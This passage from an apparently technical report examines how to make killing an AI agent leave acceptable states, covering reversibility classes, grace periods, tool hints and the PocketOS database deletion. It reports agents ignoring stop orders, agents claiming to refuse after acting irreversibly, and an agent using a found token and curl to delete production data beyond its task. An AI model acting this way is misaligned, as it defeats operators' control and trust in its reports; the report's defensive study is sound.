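The trip has seven outside requests, including the refund, and five kill points for each makes 35. If a test finds no harm in n runs at one point, the true rate of harm there could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 30 harmless runs, the rate could still be 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 harmless runs at each point, or 10,500 in all. Most of these could replay saved model responses, as Xu did, to avoid the expense of calling the model. A smaller set should use a live model, because it may call the tools in an order that the saved responses don't cover.

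The agency would have to repeat part of the sweep whenever it added a tool or whenever a provider changed how its service behaved. Each new outside request adds five more points at which the agent can be killed.

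## How far the design reaches in open-ended tasks

The agency could protect the trip because it knew all seven outside requests before the agent started. But if it asks an agent to repair its booking website or negotiate a group rate with a hotel, nobody can list the requests in advance and so test a kill at each one.

The argument that good tools would still make any kill harmless needs five premises:

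1. Every effect of the agent passes through a safeguarded tool.
2. The deployer has put each effect in the right class.
3. The deployer can describe the acceptable end states beforehand.
4. The agent can do its task while the tools hold effects back.
5. Stopping the agent does no harm in itself.

If the first two conditions hold, anything a killed agent leaves behind has not taken effect, will lapse, or has someone to fix it. The third lets the deployer check the combined result. If the fourth fails, the agent is safe but can't do its job, and the deployer will be tempted to remove the safeguards. The fifth covers harm caused by the agent's absence.

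### Effects that bypass the tools

A shell is a single tool that can cause almost any effect. Suppose the website agent has both a safeguarded `charge_card` tool and a shell. If it finds the payment company's password in a settings file, one `curl` command can charge a card with no idempotency key, no deadline and no entry in the agency's records. With a browser, the agent can click "Buy" on the airline's website without calling `reserve_flight`. The agent can also write a script that changes prices and schedule it to run every night on the web server, where it will keep running after the agent is killed.

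Mohammadi and colleagues state this limit for Atomix, which controls only calls made through its adapters, the wrappers that record and hold effects. Checks can also break, and *Airlock* (2026), a comparison of the controls in agent frameworks, reports that some errors in CrewAI's check before each tool call let the call go ahead. Isolation can fail too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

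Giving the agent fewer tools helps if the deployer removes the general ones. An agent that only has to correct prices needs `set_price`, not a shell. Where the agent does need a shell, the deployer can enforce the control beneath the shell, as YoloFS does for files. For the network, the deployer would block every outgoing connection except one to a gateway, which holds the providers' passwords and runs the safeguarded tools. The `curl` command then fails however the agent writes it. The deployer can also test the first premise by trying to reach the payment company from inside the agent's environment.

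These restrictions make the agent less capable. Without network access, a coding agent can't install a library or look up documentation, and each website the deployer allows gives the agent a limited way to cause outside effects again. Even reading can have effects, because opening a link on some websites cancels a subscription or confirms an appointment. The first premise is therefore false for an agent that has to browse arbitrary websites. The deployer should then assume that a kill can leave any effect the agent's logins permit, and restrict what those logins allow, for example by giving the agent a payment card with a 50-euro limit.

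### Effects that nobody has classed correctly

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers into five classes:

| Class | What it means | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The call changes nothing outside the agent | 333 |
| R1 | The agent's own account can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 |
| R2 | A known action offsets the effect at a limited cost | 18 |
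| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or offset the effect | 115 |

More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4, but the classes are draft judgements. Tool providers can attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes, the result differed from the draft class for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The hint gave a stricter class for 85 tools and a laxer one for 33, and nobody has established which is right in each case.

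Researchers don't even agree on how to classify a sent email. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) lists it as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Mohammadi and colleagues call it irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. Treating an email as compensable is reasonable if it gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it disclosed a customer's passport number.

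The right class can also depend on circumstances that the tool's name doesn't reveal. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a git commit. It worked for an ordinary commit, but if the commit completed a merge of two branches, the undo lost git's record that a merge had been in progress. They also closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Text in a plain text box came back in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

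A cautious default deals with some of this. Waghmare and Sufi treat any tool without a class as R4, so the agent has to ask before using it. Mohammadi and colleagues have evidence that errors on the cautious side are safer. They gave Atomix wrong descriptions of its tools and ran 200 trials of each kind of error:

| Error in the tool's description | What went wrong in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| It overstates what a call touches | Nothing |
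| It understates what a call touches | 66 conflicting changes |
| It gives the wrong class of effect | 17 irreversible effects escaped |
| It omits the compensation | 35 irreversible effects escaped |

The default doesn't help when a tool that already has a class is used in a new situation. Suppose the agency classes `post_message` as harmless because it writes to a staff chat, and a colleague later invites a hotel manager into that chat. The tool still has a class, so the agent doesn't ask, but its messages now reach an outsider. A safer tool would check who is in the chat at each call and set its class accordingly.

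### End states that nobody listed

Even correct classes describe effects one at a time, and harmless effects can add up to a harmful result. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 computer tasks in which the instruction and every screen look harmless and only their combination does damage. Agents carried out the harm in up to 92% of runs. They had usually opened the pages with the decisive facts, but did not act on what those facts and the instruction meant together. The same agents declined when the user stated the harm in one sentence.

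Zhou and colleagues let the agents finish. A kill adds the opposite problem, because some steps are harmless only when they all run. Suppose the website agent creates a 50% discount code and then restricts it to staff. If an operator kills the agent between the two calls, any customer can use the code. A deployer who reviewed only the finished job would not have considered that state.

The number of such states grows quickly with the number of effects. If an agent can cause 20 effects in any combination, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible end states. Smaller units of work reduce this number. If the agent works in five units of four effects and commits each unit before starting the next, a kill leaves some number of finished units plus any subset of the current one, which gives at most 5 × 2⁴ = 80 states. The deployer still has to accept the state after every unit, so creating the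 discount code and restricting it, for example, belong in the same unit.

Eighty states may still be too many to list, and in an open-ended task the deployer doesn't know what the effects will be, but it can describe the accepted set A by rules instead. For the agency, one rule might be that every charge has either a booking or a refund, and another that no discount code above 20% is open to the public. A program can check the staged changes against these rules before each commit, whatever path the agent took. In a small test by Mohammadi and colleagues, Atomix committed all 22 transactions that made no sense for the task when it ran on its own, and none of them when a check of this kind was added.

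Rules can also cover sequences of calls. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read any data, treats every call that could send data out as irreversible unless the deployer has approved the destination. They replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could link it to a particular call. The rule would have paused all 29 calls, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval before every write. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it raised approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904.

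The rule caught all 11 extra cases because it treats a visit to a web page as a way to leak data. It would miss a channel its designers hadn't thought of. The third premise is therefore reasonable for harms the deployer can name, such as unpaid bookings, but no set of rules establishes that the remaining states are harmless.

### Work that can wait and work that can't

Repairing the booking website suits staging well. The agent edits a copy of the code, compiles it and runs the tests. The test results are valid before any customer sees the new code because they depend only on the copy. Nearly every outside effect can wait until a person publishes the new version, and a kill before then leaves a branch that somebody can delete. The deployer can usually find the exceptions, such as a test that sends real emails, and replace them with stand-ins.

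Suppose the agency wants 20 rooms for at most 85 euros each. Negotiating this group rate is different because the agent's second message depends on the hotel's reply to the first, so the agent has to send at least the first. A language model could simulate the hotel's replies, but they might differ from the real ones. Each real message also raises the output commit problem again.

| | Repairing the website | Negotiating by email |
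|---|---|---|
| What the next step needs | A test result from the copy | The hotel's reply to a real message |
| What can wait | Nearly everything until publication | Drafts and internal notes |
| What a kill halfway leaves | An unpublished branch | An offer that the hotel may accept |
| Who can tidy up | Anyone who can delete the branch | Someone who knows what the agent promised |

Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". Once the agent causes an irreversible effect, some outcomes become unreachable, even with a better model. For each task, they measure the reversibility ratio ρ, the share of available tools that have no effects or only exactly reversible ones.

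The ratio is easy to calculate, but it leaves out when the irreversible steps happen, which matters more for a kill than how many tools can cause them. Suppose the website agent can read files, edit the copy, run tests and publish, and the negotiating agent can read its inbox, search for hotels, save drafts and send email. Both have ρ = 3/4. But if each job takes ten steps, the first agent publishes at step 10, while the second might send emails at steps 2, 5 and 8. A kill can leave either job in any of nine unfinished states. The first agent hasn't published the website in any of them, while the second has already sent at least one email in eight.

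This supports the usual advice to put irreversible steps last, which Zhai and colleagues also mention. A negotiation can follow it in part if the agency separates questions from commitments. The agent may ask what 20 rooms would cost in May and name a price that interests the agency, but only a clerk can send the acceptance. Each message can state that the agency is bound only by a clerk's written confirmation and that the enquiry lapses on Friday at noon. If an operator kills the agent, the hotel is left with an enquiry that expires by itself, as a lease does.

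The hotel still knows what the agency is willing to pay, and its staff have taken time to reply. The agency can probably accept these effects in advance, as it accepts the 20-minute hold on a seat. In other conversations, the first message already has the main effect, as when an agent asks a journalist to correct an article or tells an employee about a complaint. For such tasks the fourth premise fails, and a person should approve or write each message.

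The order also needs enforcement outside the model. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when not to act, describes agents that commit an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. Withholding the tool that sends an acceptance would have prevented this, unlike a prompt that tells the agent to leave acceptance until last.

### When stopping does the damage

Stopping a system can be dangerous even when every earlier step was correct. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares AI agents with older systems that people have had to stop. Anyone may press the red button on an escalator, but the sudden halt can injure riders. Operators must shut down a process plant in a set sequence. On a railway, the effects of a stop spread through the network.

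IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

| Stop category | What happens to the machine | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control cuts power to the moving parts at once | A hard kill |
| 1 | The machine comes to rest under power, then the control cuts it | A polite stop with a grace period, then a kill |
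| 2 | The machine comes to rest and keeps its power | A pause, with the process still running |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risks. Category 0 suits a conveyor belt that stops when its motor does. It would be wrong for a crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet, because cutting the power drops the load.

Killing an agent can also do harm when someone is relying on it to continue. Suppose an airline cancels the last flight of the evening, and the agency's agent is helping a stranded traveller by chat. It asks her to wait while it looks for a room, and then an operator kills it. The agent has bought nothing, so every tool is in an accepted state, but the traveller keeps waiting until the last hotel nearby is full. Neither staging nor an undo can help, because the harm comes from work the agent will never do. R(k) includes this outcome, since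 it covers everything that follows if the agent takes no further action.

Stopping an agent can also trigger other programs. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a task that starts when an agent's regular signal stops arriving, and recommends disabling that task before stopping the agent. Leases and heartbeats work the same way, because other programs act when the agent stops renewing or sending them. In the trip example, they cancel the booking and issue a refund, which the agency wants. A deployer should list every program that acts when the agent stops signaling and decide whether each action is acceptable after a deliberate kill.

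If a service has to continue, *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. That works for a planned stop, but a power cut leaves no time for a handover, so the replacement must already be running and take over when the agent's signal stops. It can be very simple. For the stranded traveller, a small program on another machine could notice that the chat has been silent for 30 seconds and show the phone number of the clerk on duty.

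The clerk then needs to know what the agent has promised. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments should remain traceable to the records that authorised them. In a chat, the agent could save a line before each promise, such as "told the traveller at 22:38 to expect a room by 23:15". The clerk also needs time to help everyone. If one agent program serves 40 travellers and the clerk can help four at once, a kill leaves 36 waiting. The deployer could limit the number of chats to what the staff can take over, or run the agent as separate processes so that one kill affects fewer people.

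Someone who takes over a task does not have to restart it. Zhai and colleagues tested agents whose users changed a requirement partway through a task. One method went back only to the first step that conflicted with the change. It discarded 0.78 steps per run and scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality. Cancelling everything and restarting discarded 11.41 steps per run and scored 3.17, a difference in quality too small to be meaningful. The tools were simulated and an agent continued the work, so these results are only indirect evidence about human takeover. But they suggest that it is worth keeping a record of which steps conflict with the new plan.

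Human takeover makes the fifth premise true only for services where somebody has built the fallback and has enough staff for it. Without such a fallback, the deployer should not put the agent in sole charge of anything that people depend on from minute to minute.

### Asking the agent to stop before killing it

A grace period is the agent's version of a category 1 stop. The operator asks the agent to stop, waits perhaps ten seconds, and then kills it. In that time, the agent might finish the second half of a change or tell the traveller to phone the office. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a wider range of responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it or shutting it down completely.

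One weakness of the comparison with machines is that the operator may no longer trust the model that decides how to use the grace period.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested whether agents stop when told to. Each agent had to run several commands to check a server's disk space, memory and load, and was ordered to halt after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs and averaged about 2.5 more commands after the order, which was most of the remaining work. They acknowledged the order in all 20 runs where it appeared in the conversation, but never mentioned it when it appeared in a command's output.

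Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs in the same set-up, so the result depends on the model, and all of these models are old. In a further test with six models, the harness checked for the stop order and ended the loop itself. This worked in all 120 runs, while only 23% of agents stopped when left to decide. The extra commands in the first test only read information, but 2.5 more commands in the middle of a series of payments could be expensive.

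For a grace period to work, the agent has to change its plan quickly and correctly as well as obey. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. They gave six models a request that was incomplete, wrong or too narrow. About 60% of the way through, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or dropped a condition. The agents then had up to 30 more actions to finish the changed task.

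When the user added a requirement, the results were:

| Model | Tasks completed within 30 actions of the interruption |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% |

Claude Opus 4.5 completed only about 14% of the tasks when it never received the new requirement, so the models did use the message. Most of the improvement came within ten actions, by which point Opus had reached about 50%. But even the best model failed on almost half of the tasks. In one failed run, the user changed the starting point of a journey, but the agent left the old address in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route.

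The study tested changed instructions, not orders to stop, and the models date from 2025. Finishing a changed task is also harder than leaving things tidy. Still, the results are a reason to avoid short grace periods that depend on the model. Ten seconds may allow one or two actions on a website, and these agents often needed several. They could also spend the time thinking. In tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed with and without the added requirement, it wrote an average of 2,624 more tokens when it received the message, which takes about 26 seconds at 100 tokens a second.

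The software around the model causes further difficulties. *Airlock* finds that CrewAI has no command to stop or cancel, only limits on time and number of steps. In A2A, a protocol that lets agents exchange tasks, an operator has to cancel tasks one by one, and a cancellation may fail. Khan found that such failures recur across independently designed frameworks. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case in which an approval request stays on the screen after a stop, and the step runs if the user then clicks "Allow". It suggests checking for a stop before every tool call and every new request to the model.

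A grace period can still be useful if the harness controls it:

1. When the operator asks for a stop, the harness immediately blocks all new effects and withdraws any open approval requests.
2. It waits for calls already in progress and saves their replies outside the agent.
3. It may let the model write a note for the person who takes over.
4. It kills the agent when the time is up, whether or not the note is finished.

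The second step helps most. If an agent makes a two-second call every ten seconds, a kill at a random moment has a 20% chance of interrupting one and leaving its outcome unknown. With five seconds of grace, nearly all of those replies arrive, and the clerk has a complete record. The note may also help, but the clerk should still check it against the providers' records.

Munirathinam's proposed rule for a halt also lets the agent take the smallest step needed to reach a safe state. It is safer for the deployer to choose that step in advance and have the harness perform it, for example by sending the traveller the clerk's phone number. The operator should also be able to skip the grace period when an agent is doing damage, because the calls in progress may be the harmful ones. The kill tests should run with the grace period set to zero, because a power cut allows none.

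## Who has to build it

The travel agency can write its own settlement program and decide how long a grace period lasts. It can't make an airline offer a 20-minute hold or a payment company honour an idempotency key. After a hard kill, a safeguard works only if whoever operates it is still running and can still reach the effect. That gives each party a different share of the work:

| Party | What it can do alone | What needs someone else's help |
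|---|---|---|
| Provider | Recognise a repeated key, delay a deletion, let a hold lapse, refuse a request from an expired holder | Callers have to save and send the key, and someone has to cancel an unwanted deletion in time |
| Tool protocol | Define common fields for keys, lookups and undo tools | Providers have to fill in the fields truthfully, and harnesses have to act on them |
| Harness | Save each request before sending it, attach keys, hold back emails, block unknown tools | Providers have to honour the keys, and a separate process has to settle the work after a kill |
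| Operating system | Stage file changes, end leftover background scripts, block network connections | A person has to commit the files, and only providers can deal with requests that have left the machine |
| Model developer | Train the model to check before it repeats a call and to ask before it deletes something | Everything after the kill |
| Deployer | Choose tools, narrow permissions, keep separate backups, list the accepted states, put a clerk on duty | Providers have to offer holds, lookups and cancellations |

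Even one idempotency key needs three of these parties. The payment company honours it, the harness saves it, and the agency's clerk resends it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) similarly spreads responsibility for agent risk in general across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them can make agents reliable alone. When responsibility is shared, each party can wait for the others to act, so it matters which safeguards only one party can supply.

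### What only a provider can supply

When a dead agent's log doesn't show whether a charge went through, any action the clerk takes could be wrong, and waiting leaves the question unresolved. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no software above the tool can avoid this problem. The provider can resolve it by returning the original result when the caller repeats a request, answering a status query, or sending an acknowledgment that survives a crash.

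Li estimated how much each party matters by fitting a statistical model to the LIMBO tests of duplicated actions. The model predicts which episodes end in a duplicate, and Li divided the variation it explains among the factors. "Tool contract" here means what the service promises about a call, such as whether it accepts a key and whether the caller can look up the result.

| Factor | Share when an immediate lookup can reveal what happened | Share when it can't |
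|---|---|---|
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Kind of fault | 18% | 10% |

The first column covers lost replies, misleading errors and half-finished batches, where a careful model can find out what happened and act on it. The second covers requests still in flight and requests that the network delivers twice. The model's share depends on which models are compared. In a separate experiment with frontier models only, it was 39% in the first column, because those models differed little. As careful checking becomes standard, the services will probably account for more of the remaining difference.

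Li also tested a hypothetical client with perfect information about every request in flight. Under the services' original rules, it completed the task without duplicates in only 87% of episodes, because it could not stop the network from delivering a request twice to a service without keys. When every service accepted keys and ordinary client software attached them, the figure was 99%. No harness or model can have better information than the hypothetical client, so this is strong evidence that the provider has to supply the key.

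LIMBO's results concern only repeated requests, though, and not the other jobs that only a provider can do, such as delaying a deletion.

Only the deployer knows which effects belong together, so it has to set their order and decide which unfinished states it can accept. The airline, for example, receives a request for a seat but doesn't know that the seat is useless without a hotel room.

### Working around tools that won't change

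An airline may not change its booking interface for years. Until it does, the deployer can add a wrapper that records how to undo the booking and saves the request before sending it. For local files, the operating system can provide all the protection without help from tool authors, as YoloFS does by staging every write in a layer below the agent's commands.

LIMBO doesn't show how much a better harness could help, because it compares harnesses as their makers ship them, and those behaved almost identically. Li ran the same models in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes, Codex CLI and a minimal test loop, and the choice of harness explained 3% of the variation in the first group of faults and none in the second. Li also placed software between the agent and the services to attach keys, and it worked with all four harnesses without modification.

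A harness can also make things worse if it automatically resends requests after a timeout or a server error, as many software libraries do. When Li added up to three such retries, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The easiest improvement for a harness maker is therefore to switch off automatic retries for any call that isn't known to be idempotent.

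Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding assistants in early 2026 and found that none enforces exactly-once execution where the agent meets its tools. They collected at least 45 reported issues, including these:

| Framework | Reported problem |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Tools run again when the agent resumes |
| CrewAI | A group of agents runs twice and sends its emails again |
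| Claude Code | A tool runs a second time after the user approves it |
| Google ADK | Rewinding the agent leaves its outside effects in place |
| n8n | Retries charge customers repeatedly |

A LangGraph maintainer confirmed the problem and said it was hard to fix in the current architecture. The survey counts public complaints, so popular frameworks may look worse than obscure ones, and a few complaints concern duplicated model requests that have no effect outside the framework. The researchers ran a controlled test only on Claude Code, which repeated the completed action in every trial with a restore. Still, the survey found complaints about all 12 frameworks, so a deployer shouldn't assume that a framework's "resume" button is safe.

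When someone kills an agent on purpose, automatic resumption is a bigger concern than duplicates. A framework that restarts interrupted runs handles the kill like a crash and starts the agent again. The deployer should turn that feature off or require a person to approve each restart.

A model can help before the kill by checking before it acts and by using the safeguards on offer. Checking leaves fewer mistakes for others to repair, and using the safeguards lets the rest of the system work. In LIMBO, frontier models attached an idempotency key, without being told to, in 98% of the faulty episodes where the original service accepted one. They duplicated only 1.5% of those actions, against 28% of comparable actions where the service offered an up-to-date lookup but no key. Model developers can encourage this habit in training, but the provider has to offer the key first.

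### What a tool can declare about itself

A harness can apply the right safeguard only if it has information about what a call does. In the Model Context Protocol, a tool's description can include four yes-or-no hints about its behavior. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to these hints in the current version, dated 28 July 2026.

| Hint | What "true" means | Assumed if missing |
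|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something rather than only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True |

A tool without hints counts as destructive and unsafe to repeat, which is a sensible default. But whoever writes the tool also writes its hints, and the protocol has no way to check them. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) point out that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Clients must therefore treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

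The maintainers distinguish a hint, which helps someone decide, from a contract, which has to be true. If safety depends on a statement about a tool, they want it enforced in the authorisation layer, the transport or the running software. Providers also have an incentive to understate risk. A client may skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool, so a careless provider can make its tool more convenient by wrongly labelling it read-only.

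Even a truthful `idempotentHint` can leave out details needed for a safe retry. If the payment company accepts idempotency keys, `charge_card` is safe to repeat only with the same key, but the hint has no place for the key's name or how long it lasts. The clerk also needs to know which tool looks up a charge and which one refunds it.

Trofimov and Novikov worked out what is missing from a list of eight ways in which successful calls can add up to a wrong result. Applied to the trip, they are:

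| Anomaly | Example | What the tool would need to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A successor charges the traveller twice | A way to recognise a repeated operation |
| Missing effect | The clerk closes the file, but no charge took place | A reliable answer about the outcome, and a joint commit if several effects must happen together |
| Orphaned compensation | The clerk refunds a charge that never happened | A reliable answer before the refund |
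| Uncompensated residue | The agency abandons the trip, but a non-refundable seat remains | Staging or an undo that works |
| Premature effect | The confirmation goes out before the trip is settled | A quote, a dry run or an expiring hold |
| Contaminated speculation | One agent announces a room that another agent later releases | A record of what depends on what, and control over the commit |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents change the same booking at once | Rules for ordering changes |
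| Phantom compensation | The agency cancels, but the traveller has already bought theatre tickets | Control over who sees an effect before it is final |

The idempotence hint covers a small part of the first of these eight capabilities, and none of the four hints covers the other seven. A provider can still describe a key or a lookup in the tool's own documentation, but every harness then needs specific support for that tool.

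Providers don't give much information in the existing hints either. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected descriptions of 98,291 tools from the public servers in the protocol's official registry. One publisher supplied 45% of them and filled in all four hints for each. Of the remaining tools, 47.2% had no hints. The hint about destructive changes is meaningless for read-only tools, and only 12.9% of all the tools both make changes and are labeled as destructive or not. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so they couldn't check how many of the hints are true.

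#### Three traps in the current version

Some changes in the July 2026 revision leave more for tool authors to handle. If the connection breaks, the client must resend the request with a new request ID, so that ID can't serve as an idempotency key. The tool needs a separate field that stays the same across retries.

A server can also return a question partway through a call, and the client then sends the original call again with the answer. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* warns that the developer's code determines whether the second call repeats the work. The post quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". If a tool books a room and then asks about the seat, a kill before the answer leaves the room booked, and a second call that doesn't check for that booking books another room. The tool should ask all its questions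 before it acts.

For long jobs, an optional extension gives the client a handle, an identifier for checking progress. The revision removed the command that listed all jobs, so if the agent dies with the only copy of the handle, the clerk has no standard way to find the job. The harness should therefore save the handle outside the agent as soon as it arrives.

Better declarations will take time, because the next version of the Model Context Protocol is planned for 30 March 2027 and new features will be closed off about two and a half months earlier. Proposals that miss that cutoff will wait until September. Providers can experiment sooner in `_meta`, a field for custom information, where a payment company could name its key, its lookup tool and its refund tool. Ordinary clients will ignore fields they don't recognise, so this mainly helps a deployer that controls both the client and the server.

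### The PocketOS deletion

An incident at PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies, shows how these responsibilities meet. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The founder describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task involving the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credentials problem and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway.

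The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletions. The agent used `curl` to send Railway a single request, which deleted the volume and its attached backups within nine seconds. The newest other copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data.

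Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The API's deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway recovered the database from separate copies it keeps in case of disasters. The damage was reversible, but PocketOS couldn't have known that beforehand, and for a day and a half nobody had promised to restore the data.

#### Who could have made it recoverable

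Once Railway had accepted the deletion request, killing the agent would not have stopped it. Cursor could have made the deletion less likely by blocking the agent's network access or hiding the token. The model could have checked what the volume contained or asked for permission. But none of these measures would have brought the data back. Crane published a message in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. Such an explanation is weak evidence of why a model acted, but it does confirm that written rules hadn't prevented the call.

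PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another company. That would have worked whatever Railway did, and it is the safeguard most clearly within a small deployer's control.

Railway could have made the deletion recoverable with the least effort because it had already built the mechanism. Its dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API skipped this delay. In another post, Abdelwahab shows code that starts a delayed deletion as a separate workflow, which continues even if the caller is killed. At least one customer besides PocketOS was affected. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that customer asked for any copy from before the evening of 13 April, and an employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

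Crane writes that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit tokens to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the process didn't make the choice clear. Even with those limits, a token for changing domains in the production environment might still have been able to delete production data, because the limits restrict only where a token works. Crane also wants to limit which operations a token can perform, which would have stopped this call.

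#### What changed afterwards

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too. Railway also delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab promises to review how customers create tokens and recommends Railway's own Model Context Protocol server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab adds that an agent therefore can't go rogue, but that holds only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. The PocketOS agent had a shell and an old token, and could have used them instead of the safer server.

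A delayed deletion is also weaker than a lease, which restores the old state automatically when it expires. Railway deletes the data when its 48-hour delay ends, so if an agent deletes a volume and an operator then kills the agent, somebody still has to cancel the deletion. Railway emails a link for this, but a volume deleted at five o'clock on Friday would be gone by five o'clock on Sunday. A travel agency that reopens on Monday would see the email too late. It would need a longer delay or someone to read the warnings at weekends.

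The delay also causes some confusion. In the support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes running the same deletion repeatedly because the volume still appeared in the list. An agent could easily make the same mistake. A clearer reply would give the state as "scheduled for deletion" along with the date. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), another customer wanted a volume removed at once and learned that nobody could shorten the wait. The wait is reasonable for most data, but it would be a problem for someone who urgently needs to erase a leaked file.

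### What the law requires

Railway acted after a public complaint. Legal duties could make such safeguards less dependent on publicity, but current law is mostly about whether people can stop an AI system, with little about what the stop leaves behind.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring this design. It requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state", which resembles the condition that every possible stopping point leads to a state the deployer has accepted. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that books weekend trips would probably fall outside it. The duty also applies only to the AI system, so an airline whose booking service the agent calls doesn't have to offer holds or honour idempotency keys under this rule.

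In *The Law of Stop*, Perez criticises the provision because it doesn't specify who decides on a stop, when they should decide, which states are safe, and who is responsible if the stop comes too late. A deployer could fill part of that gap with its list of accepted states, and a regulator could inspect a test that kills the agent at every step.

Other laws are no more specific. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. After an agent is killed, the things to preserve would include the log and the saved keys, because the clerk can't repair anything without them.

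Perez also analyzed 1,213 of about 1,400 reports of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly technical for agents and mostly legal authority for informational and economic harms. Two language models coded the incidents, and such collections probably miss many cases in which someone stopped a system before it did harm, so the 80% is a poor estimate of how often stops fail in general. The finding about agents is more useful because it suggests that a new legal power to stop them would achieve little without the tools to carry it out.

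Two events that Perez describes show how different the parties that stop an agent can be. In July 2026, Hugging Face had to stop an intrusion into its systems by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were. OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days later. A month earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality. Any agent in the middle of a task on those models would have been unable to continue, whatever its deployer wanted. A safe stopping point protects against that kind of interruption too.

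Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone can intervene, emergency powers over the infrastructure, and access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. A second set of rules would prepare for stops that fail. A natural addition for tools would be to require large providers to offer a lookup and a recovery period for destructive calls. That requirement would cover the airline and the hosting company, which rules about AI systems leave out.

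### Who pays and who benefits

The storage these safeguards need is often cheap. If disk space costs 0.20 euros per gigabyte a month, keeping a deleted 100-gigabyte volume for another 48 hours costs about 1.33 euros. A payment company that handles a million charges a day and saves one kilobyte for each key needs 30 gigabytes to keep those records for 30 days. Engineering costs more, since keys and lookups have to stay correct even after a crash.

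The party who pays for a safeguard often isn't the one who benefits. Let c be a provider's yearly cost for a safeguard, E the yearly loss it would prevent, and φ the share of that loss that falls on the provider. The safeguard produces a net saving overall if c < E, but the provider gains from it only if c < φE. If the safeguard costs 50,000 euros a year and would prevent a loss of 400,000, of which the provider bears 10%, the provider would spend 50,000 to save itself 40,000. It may reasonably decide not to build the safeguard, even though its customers would save far more than the safeguard costs.

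Liability and bad publicity both raise φ. Publicity probably raised it for Railway, which changed its API within a week of Crane's post. Large customers can also raise it by writing recovery periods into their contracts, but a small travel agency doesn't have that influence over an airline.

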